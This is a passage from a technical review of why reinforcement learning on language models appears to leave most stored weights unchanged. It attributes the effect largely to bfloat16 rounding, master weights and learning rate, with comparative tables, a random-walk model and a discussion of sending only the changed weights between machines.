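The two ProRL models have the lowest sparsity of any reinforcement learning runs in the table. ProRL continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and Zhu and colleagues describe more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. All five runs from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with the same weights, so differences in initial weight size can't explain why ProRL changed more of them. Longer training is a likely reason, but the runs also used different data and training recipes.

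Zhu and colleagues note that their figures are lower than earlier ones and take this as a reason to use a bfloat16-aware test. The counting rule explains only part of the difference. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, 50.4% to 87.6% of the weights in the older checkpoints are still unchanged, and the rest of the difference must come from the choice of models.

Reinforcement learning leaves far more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, even when a weight counts as unchanged only if every bit is the same. Shiromani's bit-for-bit comparison confirms this for a different set of models. About 1% of weights were unchanged after each of two supervised stages, compared with 53% to 79% after RLVR.

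A relative tolerance can be too wide as well. *PRISM* (2026), a study of the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, counts a weight as changed only if it has moved by more than 1%. This threshold is larger than one bfloat16 spacing, so it excludes every move to a neighbouring stored value. In four released models that Shiromani examined, half to two thirds of the changed weights had moved by only one spacing. Counting these weights as unchanged would raise the unchanged share of the Tulu 3 8B model after RLVR from 79% to 93%. *PRISM*'s figure of 5% to 6% changed after 960 steps of reinforcement learning is therefore not comparable with Zhu's.

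### Choosing which versions to compare

The choice of starting checkpoint can affect the measured sparsity even more than the tolerance does. Mukherjee and colleagues' evidence that DPO can change most weights comes partly from Zephyr 7B, for which they reported 7.7% of weights unchanged. Shiromani compared Zephyr with the supervised model its developers started DPO from and found 26% of weights bit-identical. Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance, which can only raise the unchanged share, yet their figure is lower, so the two figures can't describe the same pair of files. The 7.7% may measure the difference from an earlier model, before supervised fine-tuning, which would make it weak evidence about DPO because it would include the changes from both stages.

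Measured sparsity also depends on the number of steps between the two versions being compared. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, sparsity was about 99% per step and fell only slightly over longer intervals, staying above 98% for up to eight steps. They also tested a method in which several machines train separately for four or eight steps and then combine their changes in one further update. From one combined model to the next, 93.9% to 95.7% of the values stayed the same. All these figures come from GRPO at the same learning rate.

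Multiplying the per-step figures underestimates the sparsity of a longer interval. If each step changed an independent random 1% of the weights, 92.3% (0.99⁸) would be unchanged after eight steps and only 1.8% after 400. The measured figure after eight steps is above 98%. Many of the changes must therefore affect weights that had already changed a few steps earlier, or return weights to a previous value. A weight near the edge of its rounding cell can do both, because one small movement takes it across the edge and another brings it back.

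The PRIME checkpoints show the same pattern over longer intervals. On average, 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. Over 20 intervals, this adds up to 140% of the model, but only about 28% of the weights ever changed, so each of those weights changed in about five intervals on average. Similarly, per-step sparsity can stay near 99% while end-to-end sparsity falls much lower.

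*PRISM* tracked the weights of two models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, during reinforcement learning. About 1.5% of the weights had changed by more than 1% at step 20, and 5% to 6% had done so at step 960. Most of the total distance from the starting weights built up in the first 200 to 400 steps and then levelled off, while the number of weights past the 1% threshold kept growing.

### Equal counts, unequal changes

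In float32, nearly every weight counts as changed, even if it moved very little. A weight of 0.01 counts as changed if it moves by 10⁻⁹, and a weight of 10⁻⁵ if it moves by 10⁻¹².

Shiromani trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights using SFT, DPO and GRPO, and kept a float32 copy of the weights in each main comparison. The unchanged share was 0.00 in all of these runs, even though the weights moved about a hundred times as far in one SFT run as in one GRPO run. The length of the change vector was 3.7% of the length of the original weight vector at the end of the SFT run and 0.034% at the end of the GRPO run. A float32 count can still detect weights that didn't change. In a 7-billion-weight model, 4.3% to 4.5% of the weights were unchanged, and these belonged to unused vocabulary entries.

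One alternative is to compare each weight's change with the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values at that weight. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for reinforcement learning across distant computers, does this for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Of the weights with a non-zero float32 change over one step, only 1.27% also changed in bfloat16. The ratio of change to gap shows how close the other weights came to changing in bfloat16, which a count of changed weights does not show.

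Another alternative is to measure how concentrated the change is. If Δᵢ is the change in weight i, the share held by the top 1% of weights is

(sum of Δᵢ² over the 1% of weights that changed most) / (sum of Δᵢ² over all weights)

Suppose that 99 weights move by 10⁻⁶ and one moves by 10⁻⁴. The one large change accounts for 99% of the total squared change. If all 100 weights had moved equally, each would account for 1%. For random changes drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest 1% of changes account for about 8.5%. A float32 count would show 100% of the weights as changed in all three cases.

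Researchers rarely report this share for reinforcement learning, but Shiromani's measurements allow a rough estimate. Shiromani took four released models, removed every change smaller than two bfloat16 spacings, and measured the length of the remaining change. Squaring the ratio of the lengths gives the last column below.

| Model and training | Weights changed | Weights that moved two spacings or more | Their share of the squared change |
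|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 52% | 25% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 33% | 14% | 35% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 24% | 8% | 27% |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 21% | 7% | 25% |

In the RLVR model, the 7% of weights that moved by the most spacings hold 25% of the squared change. Under the bell curve, the 7% with the largest absolute changes would hold 35%. These can be different weights, because counting in spacings favours small weights. One spacing for a weight of 0.1 is 64 times as large as for a weight of 0.001, so its square is 4,096 times as large. The top 7% by absolute change must hold at least 25% of the squared change, but they could hold far more. The figures are therefore compatible with changes no more concentrated than random noise, and also with a small group of weights accounting for most of the change.

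More papers measure concentration across patterns in a matrix than across single weights. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the squares of these sizes add up to the sum of the squared entries. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) and *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) both compute the square root of the share of the squared change held by the top 1% of patterns, so a value of 0.5 means that these patterns hold 25% of the squared change.

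Reinforcement learning changes can be highly concentrated by this kind of measure. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) keeps only the largest pattern in each matrix and scales it up to the length of the full change. The scaling factors imply that this one pattern holds about 18% of the squared change in a Qwen model, 13% in a Llama model and 9% in a Mistral model. The largest pattern in a random square matrix with 4,096 rows would hold about 0.1%. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that a block built from the leading patterns of the change captured 63.8% of the squared change in a DeepSeek model, compared with 7.0% for a block of the same size built from the leading patterns of the original weights.

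These results are consistent with the finding that the changes have nearly full rank. Rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so, like a count of non-zero weight changes, it treats tiny values the same as large ones. A matrix can have full rank even if a few singular values account for most of the change and thousands of tiny ones account for the rest. Rounding probably also raises the rank, since it turns a smooth change into scattered jumps.

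It is less clear whether reinforcement learning concentrates its changes more than supervised training does. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that it did in the middle and later layers of its models, while *ReDraft* found that supervised fine-tuning produced the most concentrated changes of the methods it compared. The two papers studied different models and tasks.

Concentration across patterns is also weak evidence of concentration across weights. If every entry of a matrix changes by the same amount, a single pattern accounts for the entire change, but the top 1% of weights account for only 1% of it. Measuring each weight's share accurately would require float32 copies of the weights from the start and end of a run, because bfloat16 rounds a change of just over half the gap between adjacent representable values up to the full gap.

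## Where in training does the sparsity appear, and what makes it vanish?

The sparsity appears at the end of an optimizer step, when the training program rounds the updated weights to bfloat16. Before this rounding, almost every weight has a non-zero gradient, and almost every float32 weight changes. Most of the sparsity disappears if researchers read the weights in a more precise format, and higher learning rates also reduce it. The results of two of the best-known experiments don't include percentages.

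### From gradient to stored weight

Most reinforcement learning software uses mixed-precision training, in which the model computes with bfloat16 weights while the optimizer updates a float32 copy, called the master weights. After each step, the program rounds the master weights to bfloat16 and uses the rounded copy to generate new answers and compute the next gradients. A bfloat16 weight could stay the same because its gradient was zero, because Adam's step was negligible, or because rounding hid the change in the master weight.

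Miahi and Belilovsky measured the two ends of this process. They used GRPO to train five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 7,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained each model for 400 steps with each of four random seeds. Every step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They turned off weight decay and the KL penalty so that neither could influence the weight changes.

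Fewer than 1% of the gradients were exactly zero at any point in training, whichever model or learning rate they used. Yet between 98.9% and 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same in an average step, depending on the model. The figure was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points across steps, and even the least sparse step left more than 98% of the weights unchanged. (One appendix puts the unchanged share at about 97%, which would mean three times as many changes. The contrast with the gradients is enormous either way.)

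The main runs kept the weights in bfloat16. Miahi and Belilovsky also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with float32 master weights, and sparsity stayed above 99.4% when they compared the bfloat16-rounded copies from one step to the next. Keeping a float32 copy in the optimizer therefore does not remove the sparsity seen in bfloat16.

The gradient measurements rule out the simplest version of the subnetwork account, in which unchanged weights receive no gradient. If 72% of the weights had never received a gradient, as a literal reading of the PRIME checkpoints would suggest, at most 28% of the gradients could have been non-zero. Miahi and Belilovsky tested GRPO, not PRIME or DPO, but the result is unlikely to be specific to GRPO. A language model's layers are densely connected, so an error in the output normally produces at least a small gradient for nearly every weight used to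 compute that output.

Like a count of changed weights, though, a count of non-zero gradients gives no idea of their sizes, and some may be tiny.

Hu and colleagues examined the stage between the gradient and the stored weight. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They compared both the master weights and the bfloat16 weights before and after each synchronization, when the training machines send new weights to the machines that generate answers. A synchronization can follow one or more optimizer steps.

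| Training setting | float32 weights changed | bfloat16 weights changed | Tensors with no bfloat16 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.46% | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| DAPO | 99.47% | 0.60% | 5.0% |
| GSPO | 99.47% | 0.60% | 6.0% |
| Asynchronous | 99.44% | 0.60% | 5.4% |
| Agentic | 99.68% | 0.70% | 5.4% |

GSPO is similar to GRPO but compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single words. In the asynchronous setting, generation and training run at the same time, so some answers come from slightly outdated weights. In the agentic setting, the model carries out tasks over several actions. The results varied little across the five settings. In each, more than 99% of the weights changed before rounding, but fewer than 1% still differed after it.

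The averages probably cover a fairly short stretch of training. The share of weights that changed in bfloat16 fell from about 0.75% at the first synchronizations to below 0.56% by the eighth, and a long run at that lower level would have brought the average below 0.6%.

Even the 0.5% of float32 weights that stayed the same may have done so largely because of rounding. For example, with a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, float32 rounds away any step smaller than about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly a thousandth of the learning rate. If the gradients are pure noise, Adam's steps roughly follow a bell curve with a root-mean-square size of 0.23 times the learning rate, and about 0.3% of them would be that small. Float32 would round these steps away, just as bfloat16 rounds away larger ones.

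The last column of the table shows that the unchanged weights are mixed in with the changed ones. About 95% of tensors (blocks of weights, typically matrices) contained at least one change at each synchronization. In a mixture-of-experts model, the changes were also spread across the experts rather than concentrated in the ones the model uses most. Over ten consecutive synchronizations, 98.0% of the expert tensors changed every time and only 0.5% never changed.

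The pattern also holds across model sizes. Hu and colleagues repeated the bfloat16 measurement on models with 8, 30, 106 and 671 billion weights, and about 98% or more of the weights stayed the same from the first synchronization onwards. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed 99.5% within a few synchronizations. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because more of its weights are too large for the updates to change. Size alone can't explain the differences, because the 106-billion-weight model had the lowest sparsity, at 98% to 99%.

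### The same run in four formats

Hu and colleagues also compared how many weights changed in different number formats during a GRPO run:

| Format | Weights changed | Change expected from spacing alone |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% | – |
| FP16 | 2.43% | 4.91% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.066% | 0.038% |

With the same learning algorithm, data and model, the share of weights that appear unchanged rises from 0.5% to 99.9% as the number format gets coarser. This is the clearest evidence that the sparsity comes from rounding, because a property of the learning process itself wouldn't depend on the format used to read the weights afterward.

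The last column is an illustration, not a published result. It scales the bfloat16 figure by the number of rounding boundaries a weight would cross as it moves. FP16 has eight times as many boundaries as bfloat16, and the E4M3 version of FP8 has one sixteenth as many. The measured shares follow the same order as these estimates but vary less. FP16 shows four times as many changed weights as bfloat16, and FP8 about a ninth as many. This is at least partly because a weight that crosses several boundaries in one update counts only once. Multiple crossings happen mostly to small weights, and more often in finer formats.

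Miahi and Belilovsky had predicted the direction of the FP8 result from the spacing between FP8 values and the sizes of the weights. They projected that, at their learning rate, about 99.7% of weights in FP8 and about 99.85% in the 4-bit format MXFP4 would stay the same at each step. Hu and colleagues measured 99.93% for FP8 on a different model, but the MXFP4 figure is still only a projection.

### Training in float32

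Examining one run in several formats shows where the sparsity arises, but finding out whether a model would learn differently if its weights could store every small change requires repeating the training at higher precision. The usual reference is Shenfeld and colleagues, who report that the same training in float32 gave models "with identical performance but without any sparsity in their weight updates". This result takes up a single sentence in a discussion of rejected explanations for forgetting.

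Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs all started from Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct and covered mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO with 64 answers per prompt, no KL penalty and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. They don't say which of these tasks and learning rates the float32 comparison used, how sparse the bfloat16 version was, how they counted changes, or what "identical" means in points of accuracy. In their table of possible predictors of forgetting, the entry for sparsity is "N/A".

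Later papers describe the result slightly differently. Zhu and colleagues write that sparsity "mostly vanishes" in float32 and that performance doesn't improve, while Miahi and Belilovsky write that float32 eliminates sparsity entirely. The original paper's wording supports the stronger claim, but it gives no percentage, so the claim can't be checked. There is little doubt that float32 reduces sparsity, since Hu and colleagues also found that nearly all float32 master weights changed, and they gave figures.

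The missing bfloat16 percentage matters more, because these learning rates are high for reinforcement learning. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the critical weight size is 0.0128, which is larger than the median weight in four of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, so a single full-sized Adam step could change a large share of the stored weights. In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, only 52% to 60% of the weights were unchanged at the end of training at that rate. The bfloat16 runs may therefore have been much less sparse than the ones that started the debate, which would make the contrast with float32 smaller.

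Moving a whole training run to float32 changes how the weights are stored, but it also makes the model's calculations more exact, which slightly alters the gradients and the answers the model samples. Comparing formats within a single run is therefore a better-controlled test of where the sparsity comes from. The float32 run also shows that a model can learn the task equally well whether or not its stored weights include the small changes.

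### Taking larger steps

If rounding hides the changes, larger steps should make more of them visible. Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, and reported that the sparsity "largely disappears". Their default rate was 10⁻⁶, with four optimizer updates per batch of answers, but they don't give the higher rate or the remaining sparsity. They also don't say whether the model still learned the task, which is a serious omission because a rate high enough to change every stored weight might also ruin the model.

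They take the disappearance of sparsity at a higher learning rate as support for their view that sparsity is a by-product of a bias in where training changes the weights. The result is evidence against the idea that the unchanged weights had zero gradients, since multiplying zero by a larger learning rate still gives zero. But it doesn't show whether the changes are biased, because raising the learning rate would also make the sparsity disappear if training moved every weight by the same small amount.

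Miahi and Belilovsky studied a narrower range of learning rates in more detail, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Sparsity fell steadily as the rate rose, whether they compared weights across one step or several. Even at the highest rate, more than 97% of the weights were the same after 32 steps. Learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable.

The sizes of the weights explain why. A full-sized step from the middle of the rounding cell would register in half of a model's weights only if the critical size, 256η, reached the median weight size. For the five models, this requires a learning rate between 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 8 to 14 times the rate at which Miahi and Belilovsky saw instability.

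That limit isn't universal. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model of similar size at 2 to 10 times that rate with a related algorithm, and many of their models learned their tasks. Their setup also differed in the number of answers per prompt and the form of the loss, either of which could affect stability. Stable reinforcement learning therefore may not always look sparse in bfloat16, but it does look sparse from one step to the next at rates near 10⁻⁶, which many published recipes use.

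#### The dip during warm-up

The learning rate also changes within each run, which provides another test. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the rate from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 20 steps, a common precaution called warm-up, and then held it constant. Sparsity began near 100%, when the updates were almost zero, and fell to about 98% around step 20, as the rate reached its full value. It rose again over the next 20 to 30 steps and settled between 99% and 99.5%. The dip was deeper, at about 97%, when they compared weights 32 steps apart.

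They describe this as direct confirmation that the learning rate controls sparsity. The fall in sparsity fits that description well, but the recovery doesn't, because the share of weights that changed per step dropped from about 2% to between 0.5% and 1% while the learning rate was constant. Something else must have caused that drop.

Their explanation is that Adam's average of recent gradients responded faster than its average of squared gradients, which briefly made the steps larger than usual. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the ratio of the two averages during training. Gradients that pointed in a more consistent direction early on would have had the same effect, since fewer of them would have cancelled out. In both cases the size of the actual step matters, and it depends on more than the learning rate.

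The choice of optimizer also affects sparsity. Plain gradient descent lacks Adam's rescaling, and training programs often cap the length of the whole gradient vector at 1. If a gradient of that length is spread evenly over 1.5 billion weights, each weight gets only about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. At the same learning rate, the step would then be tens of thousands of times smaller than a full-sized Adam step. Miahi and Belilovsky note that gradient descent with such a cap might be as sparse as Adam or sparser, though they didn't test it. The smaller steps may partly explain why the Illinois group saw so few changed weights when it replaced Adam with gradient descent, although a higher learning rate would offset some of the difference.

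#### Older answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attributed sparsity to training on data close to the model's own output. Miahi and Belilovsky varied this too, by having the model generate new answers only once every 32 steps instead of at every step. Per-step sparsity fell from about 99.4% to 98.7%, which means that roughly twice as many weights changed per step, though the effect looks small next to that of the number format. This is a mild test of the data explanation, because even the oldest answers came from a version of the model at most 31 steps behind, which at this learning rate is still very similar to the current one.

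### What the float32 counts leave open

Together, these experiments show that the format's precision and the step size control how much sparsity is visible. They provide much less evidence about how the float32 changes are distributed, because a count of changed weights can't distinguish evenly spread changes from concentrated ones. Hu and colleagues had the master weights needed to check this, from before and after each synchronization, but they report only the share of weights that changed.

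Hu and colleagues report that the same positions keep changing in bfloat16. For each synchronization in the GRPO run, they measured the share of changed positions that had already changed at an earlier synchronization. In a typical tensor, this share rose from around half at the start to roughly three quarters by the tenth step. If each synchronization changed an independent random 0.61% of the weights, the share would be about 6% after ten synchronizations. They conclude that a persistent "hot" group of weights accounts for most of the updates.

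The updates that survive rounding recur at the same positions, but the float32 changes needn't be concentrated there. Stored values are spaced more closely for small weights, so these weights change stored value repeatedly even if they move no further than others. Weights near the boundary between two stored values can also flip back and forth between them. Both effects would produce recurring positions even if all the weights moved by equal amounts in float32. Distinguishing these effects from a real concentration of learning would require comparing the sizes of the float32 changes at the recurring positions with those elsewhere.

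### Sending only the changed weights

Whatever its cause, the sparsity greatly reduces the data sent in each synchronization. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full bfloat16 copy takes 14 GB. Miahi and Belilovsky, and Hu and colleagues, send only the positions of the changed weights and their new values. Each changed weight takes six bytes instead of two because its position adds four, but with 0.61% of the weights changed, the message is still about 54 times smaller than a full copy. Compression makes it around 100 times smaller.

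The method gives the receiving machines the same bfloat16 model as a full transfer would, because they overwrite the old values with the exact new ones. Hu and colleagues checked this bit for bit at every synchronization of a 500-step run. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the average transfer for a 7-billion-weight model to 108 MB in a system spread over the public internet. Hu and colleagues reduced the time to send a 106-billion-weight model on a slower network from 45.6 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

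Exchanging updates between several training machines is harder because the machines need to combine their float32 progress, and dropping every change too small for bfloat16 would lose much of it. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore have each machine keep its unsent changes in a buffer and add them to the next round. Each machine sends only 3.6% to 5.2% of the float32 values per round, and the models reach about the same accuracy as with a full exchange. The models sometimes improve more slowly early in training, until the buffered changes have grown large enough to send.

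## Are sub-resolution changes lost or only delayed, and what would rounding alone predict?

Rounding can destroy a small weight change or only delay it, depending on the precision of the weights the optimizer updates. If those weights are in bfloat16, an update too small to change the stored value is lost. If they are in float32, such updates add up and may eventually change the bfloat16 value, although saving the finished model in bfloat16 discards any accumulated change that is still too small to do so. Even with float32 accumulation, purely random movement of every weight would leave many stored bfloat16 values unchanged. This accounts for much of the measured sparsity, but it does not easily explain the sparsity of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

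### Where the optimizer keeps the weights

Three set-ups are common. In pure bfloat16 training, the optimizer adds each step directly to a bfloat16 weight. In mixed-precision training, it updates float32 master weights. Pure float32 training has no bfloat16 copy.

Developers can easily train in pure bfloat16 by accident. Shiromani describes a common configuration in which the developer loads a model in bfloat16 and then turns on the trainer's bfloat16 option. This looks like mixed precision but creates no master copy. Singh checked 12 open codebases for robot models, and in 9 of them a default or documented recipe trains bfloat16 weights without a master copy. The guides for one codebase, LeRobot, use the term "mixed precision" for this setup.

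The main studies of sparsity used different set-ups:

| Study | Weights the optimizer updated |
|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Mixed precision in their own DPO run; often unknown for the public checkpoints |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | float32 in one version; in the bfloat16 version, unclear whether there were master weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mixed precision in their own runs; often unknown for the public checkpoints |
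| Miahi and Belilovsky | bfloat16 in the main runs; float32 master weights in one further experiment |
| Hu and colleagues | float32 master weights |

Miahi and Belilovsky found that per-step sparsity was about as high with master weights as without them, so it can't show whether absorbed updates are lost or only delayed. That difference appears only over many steps.

### Without master weights, large weights never move

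In pure bfloat16 training, a weight above the critical size is too large for one step to change, and a thousand steps of the same size won't change it either. Each step starts from the middle of the rounding cell, so the updates don't accumulate.

Shiromani trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights in pure bfloat16 for 40 steps. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 93% of the weights were bit-identical afterwards, and no weight larger than 0.003 had changed. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% were identical. Compared with training that used float32 master weights, the weights moved half as far at the higher rate and a tenth as far at the lower one. Pure bfloat16 thus behaves like a reduced learning rate, and the reduction is proportionally larger when the nominal rate is lower.

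Altaf (2026) ran into the same problem in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In a first round of fine-tuning with bfloat16 weights, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and repeated them with float32 weights, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

This limit also appears in models published by others. Singh examined 40 fine-tuned versions of a robot model whose default recipe keeps most trainable weights in bfloat16. At the default learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a full-sized step can't change 11.6% of the weights examined. In all 40 models, more than 11.6% of the weights were still identical to those in the starting model, and the median was 22%.

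The same reasoning can help show whether a training run accumulated changes in float32. With Adam's usual settings, no step can exceed 7.27 times the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, even a step that large can't change a bfloat16 weight whose magnitude is above 0.002, and only about 6% to 13% of the weights in typical Qwen, Llama and Gemma models are below that threshold. Yet 20.3% of the weights changed in Zhu and colleagues' own run on Qwen3-8B, and their default rate is 10⁻⁶. Unless Qwen3's weights are unusually small, the run must have accumulated changes in float32.

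Whether sub-resolution changes are lost or delayed also affects how to read Miahi and Belilovsky's longer comparisons. A full-sized step at their learning rate can change only about 3% to 7% of the weights, so sparsity in pure bfloat16 could hardly have fallen far over 32 steps. With master weights, it would probably fall faster as delayed changes appeared, but their experiment with master weights compares only consecutive steps.

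### With master weights, changes arrive late

Once a master weight has left its first rounding cell, it can be anywhere in a cell. Its average distance from the rounded copy is a quarter of the spacing between rounded values, or about 15 full-sized steps for a weight of 0.01 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The model that generates answers therefore lags behind the model the optimizer is training. Wang and Wang cite a measurement by Gao and Gao in which only 0.4% to 0.5% of the generating model's weights changed per step, and the model lagged many steps behind its master.

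The lag is worst at the start of a run, when every weight is in the middle of its cell. Nazemi and colleagues found that after the first four optimizer steps, only 1.16% of the weights had changed in bfloat16, compared with 9.21% in the finer FP16. The bfloat16 runs had lower test scores than the FP16 runs early in training but usually caught up later, as expected if rounding delays updates. Raising the learning rate also closed the gap, but it moved the model's output probabilities further from those of the starting model.

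Delayed changes can still be lost when training ends. Developers usually publish only the bfloat16 copy, so each weight loses the difference between its master value and its rounded value, up to half a spacing. If another team continues training from that file, every weight starts in the middle of its cell again.

### Keeping small updates in 16 bits

According to Singh, *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced the master copy because networks with only FP16 weights lost small updates and accuracy. With Adam, mixed precision needs 14 bytes of memory per weight, of which the master copy takes four, the two running averages eight and the 16-bit copy two. Stochastic rounding and compensated summation are the two main ways to do without the master copy.

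Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring stored values at random, with a higher chance for the nearer one. *Collage* (2024), a paper on low-precision training, gives its main property:

E[SR(x)] = x

Here SR(x) is the rounded value, and E is the average over the random choice. For the earlier weight of 0.01, with a spacing of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ and a step of 10⁻⁶, stochastic rounding moves the weight by a full spacing about once in 61 steps, so it moves by the right amount on average. After 1,000 steps in one direction, the weight should have moved by 10⁻³, but noise would typically put the actual movement off by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

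Nazemi and colleagues avoided most of this noise by keeping the float32 master weights and applying stochastic rounding only to the copy used for computation. Errors in that copy don't build up, because the program makes a new copy from the master weights each time. This method was enough to close the gap between bfloat16 and FP16.

Compensated summation, or Kahan summation, stores the rounding error in a second 16-bit number, c, and adds it to the next step. Each update has three parts:

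y = Δw + c

w′ = bf16(w + y)

c′ = y − (w′ − w)

For the weight of 0.01, c grows by 10⁻⁶ at each step until it reaches 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. At the 31st step the weight jumps by 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, and c becomes about −3.0 × 10⁻⁵, which offsets the overshoot. Bfloat16 can store c accurately enough because c is small, and the spacing between bfloat16 values near 3 × 10⁻⁵ is only about 10⁻⁷.

With Adam, Kahan summation needs eight bytes of memory per weight, two each for the weight, the two running averages and the compensation term c. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* reports that this is 33% less than pure 32-bit training and 43% less than mixed precision. The stored weight still changes only in whole steps of BFloat16 spacing, so the count of changed weights would be about the same as with a master copy.

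### Do float32 optimizer states rule out rounding as the cause?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the float32 optimizer states in their training library, verl, that training must also be consistently biased towards certain positions.

"Optimizer states" usually means Adam's running averages, and keeping those in float32 doesn't prevent an update from being lost to rounding if the weight is in bfloat16. But their run almost certainly had float32 master weights too, in which case part of the argument is right. If every master weight moved steadily in one direction, almost every stored bfloat16 value would eventually change. At 10⁻⁶ per step, 1,000 steps add up to 10⁻³, which is more than half the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values for any weight below 0.5 in magnitude.

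High end-to-end sparsity in a mixed-precision run is therefore evidence about training as well as the number format, because it means that most weights ended close to where they started. If a weight of 0.02 has the same stored value after 8,000 steps, its net movement is less than 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. This averages less than 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ per step, which is under 1% of a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

A weight can end up close to its starting point because training barely updated it, or because it took thousands of steps that mostly cancelled out. The second explanation requires neither a special subnetwork nor a preference for certain positions, so a small net change doesn't establish either. The Three-Gate Theory also attributes each stored change to a single step larger than about half the spacing between adjacent representable values, which holds only in pure bfloat16.

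### What random movement would look like

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much sparsity to expect if every weight takes part equally in training. It assumes that each weight's gradients average zero and are independent from step to step. It also assumes a constant learning rate η, no weight decay, and an optimizer that keeps float32 master weights that start exactly on bfloat16 values.

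With gradients like these, a single Adam step is only about 0.23η in size, but successive steps are similar because they average many of the same gradients. Over a long run, each gradient contributes to the sum of the averages with a total weight of

(1 − β₁)(1 + β₁ + β₁² + …) = 1

The total movement is thus roughly a sum of N independent gradients, divided by their typical size and multiplied by η. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation η√N, and the chance that the stored value differs at the end is

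P(changed) = P(|Z| > half the spacing / (η√N))

where Z is a standard normal variable. For η = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives the middle column of this table:

| Weight | Changed after 100 steps | Changed after 1,000 steps | Changed after 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 45% | 81% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 33% | 73% |
| 0.03 | less than 0.1% | 5% | 49% |

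All of these weights moved at nearly every step. The large ones appear unchanged after 1,000 steps because random movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Steady movement at the full learning rate would have visibly changed all of them.

To get a figure for a whole model, assume that its weights follow a bell curve around zero with the median size that researchers have measured. At η = 10⁻⁶, the share of weights that stay unchanged is then:

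| Model | Median weight | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps | 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0099 | 84% | 58% | 41% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0177 | 91% | 74% | 59% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.025 | 94% | 81% | 68% | 54% |

These figures are in the same range as the 36% to 92% that Zhu and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning. The agreement is suggestive but not a strict test, because many predictions would fall in so wide a range, and the learning rates and numbers of updates used to train many public models are unknown.

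Nazemi and colleagues' early counts allow a stricter one, since they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and published the weight sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Adam's first few steps are larger than later ones because its averages contain so few gradients. Taking this into account, the random model predicts that four steps change about 1.5% of that model's weights in bfloat16 and 12% in FP16. They measured 1.16% and 9.21%. Four full-sized steps in the same direction would have changed about 4% and 33%. (This assumes that the counts come from the same model and that the learning rate had no warm-up.)

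### How sparsity falls as training goes on

The random model predicts that sparsity falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The prediction depends almost entirely on one ratio, the standard deviation of the movement divided by the root-mean-square size of the weights. A measured sparsity can therefore be turned into the amount of random movement that would produce it, without knowing the learning rate:

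| Run | Reported length | Unchanged | Movement needed, relative to weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (Eurus 2 7B) | under 400 steps | 75.3% | 0.11% |
| ProRL | more than 3,000 steps | 38.4% | 0.40% |
| ProRL-v2 | more than 3,000 steps | 36.3% | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 8,000 steps | 86.0% | 0.06% |

Measurements of OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion weights, give movements of a similar size. Altaf found that 39% of its weights were unchanged after DPO and 52% after the reinforcement learning stage that followed. For these shares, the random model needs movements of about 0.40% and 0.26%. Altaf measured both changes at under half a percent of the size of the weights. (Shiromani's figure for the DPO stage is 48% unchanged. The two counts may cover different parts of the model, since Altaf left out the embeddings.)

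#### PRIME

The random model can easily match PRIME's final sparsity after about 250 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, or 1,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own PRIME training. One reported step can include several updates, so the number of reported steps may be smaller.

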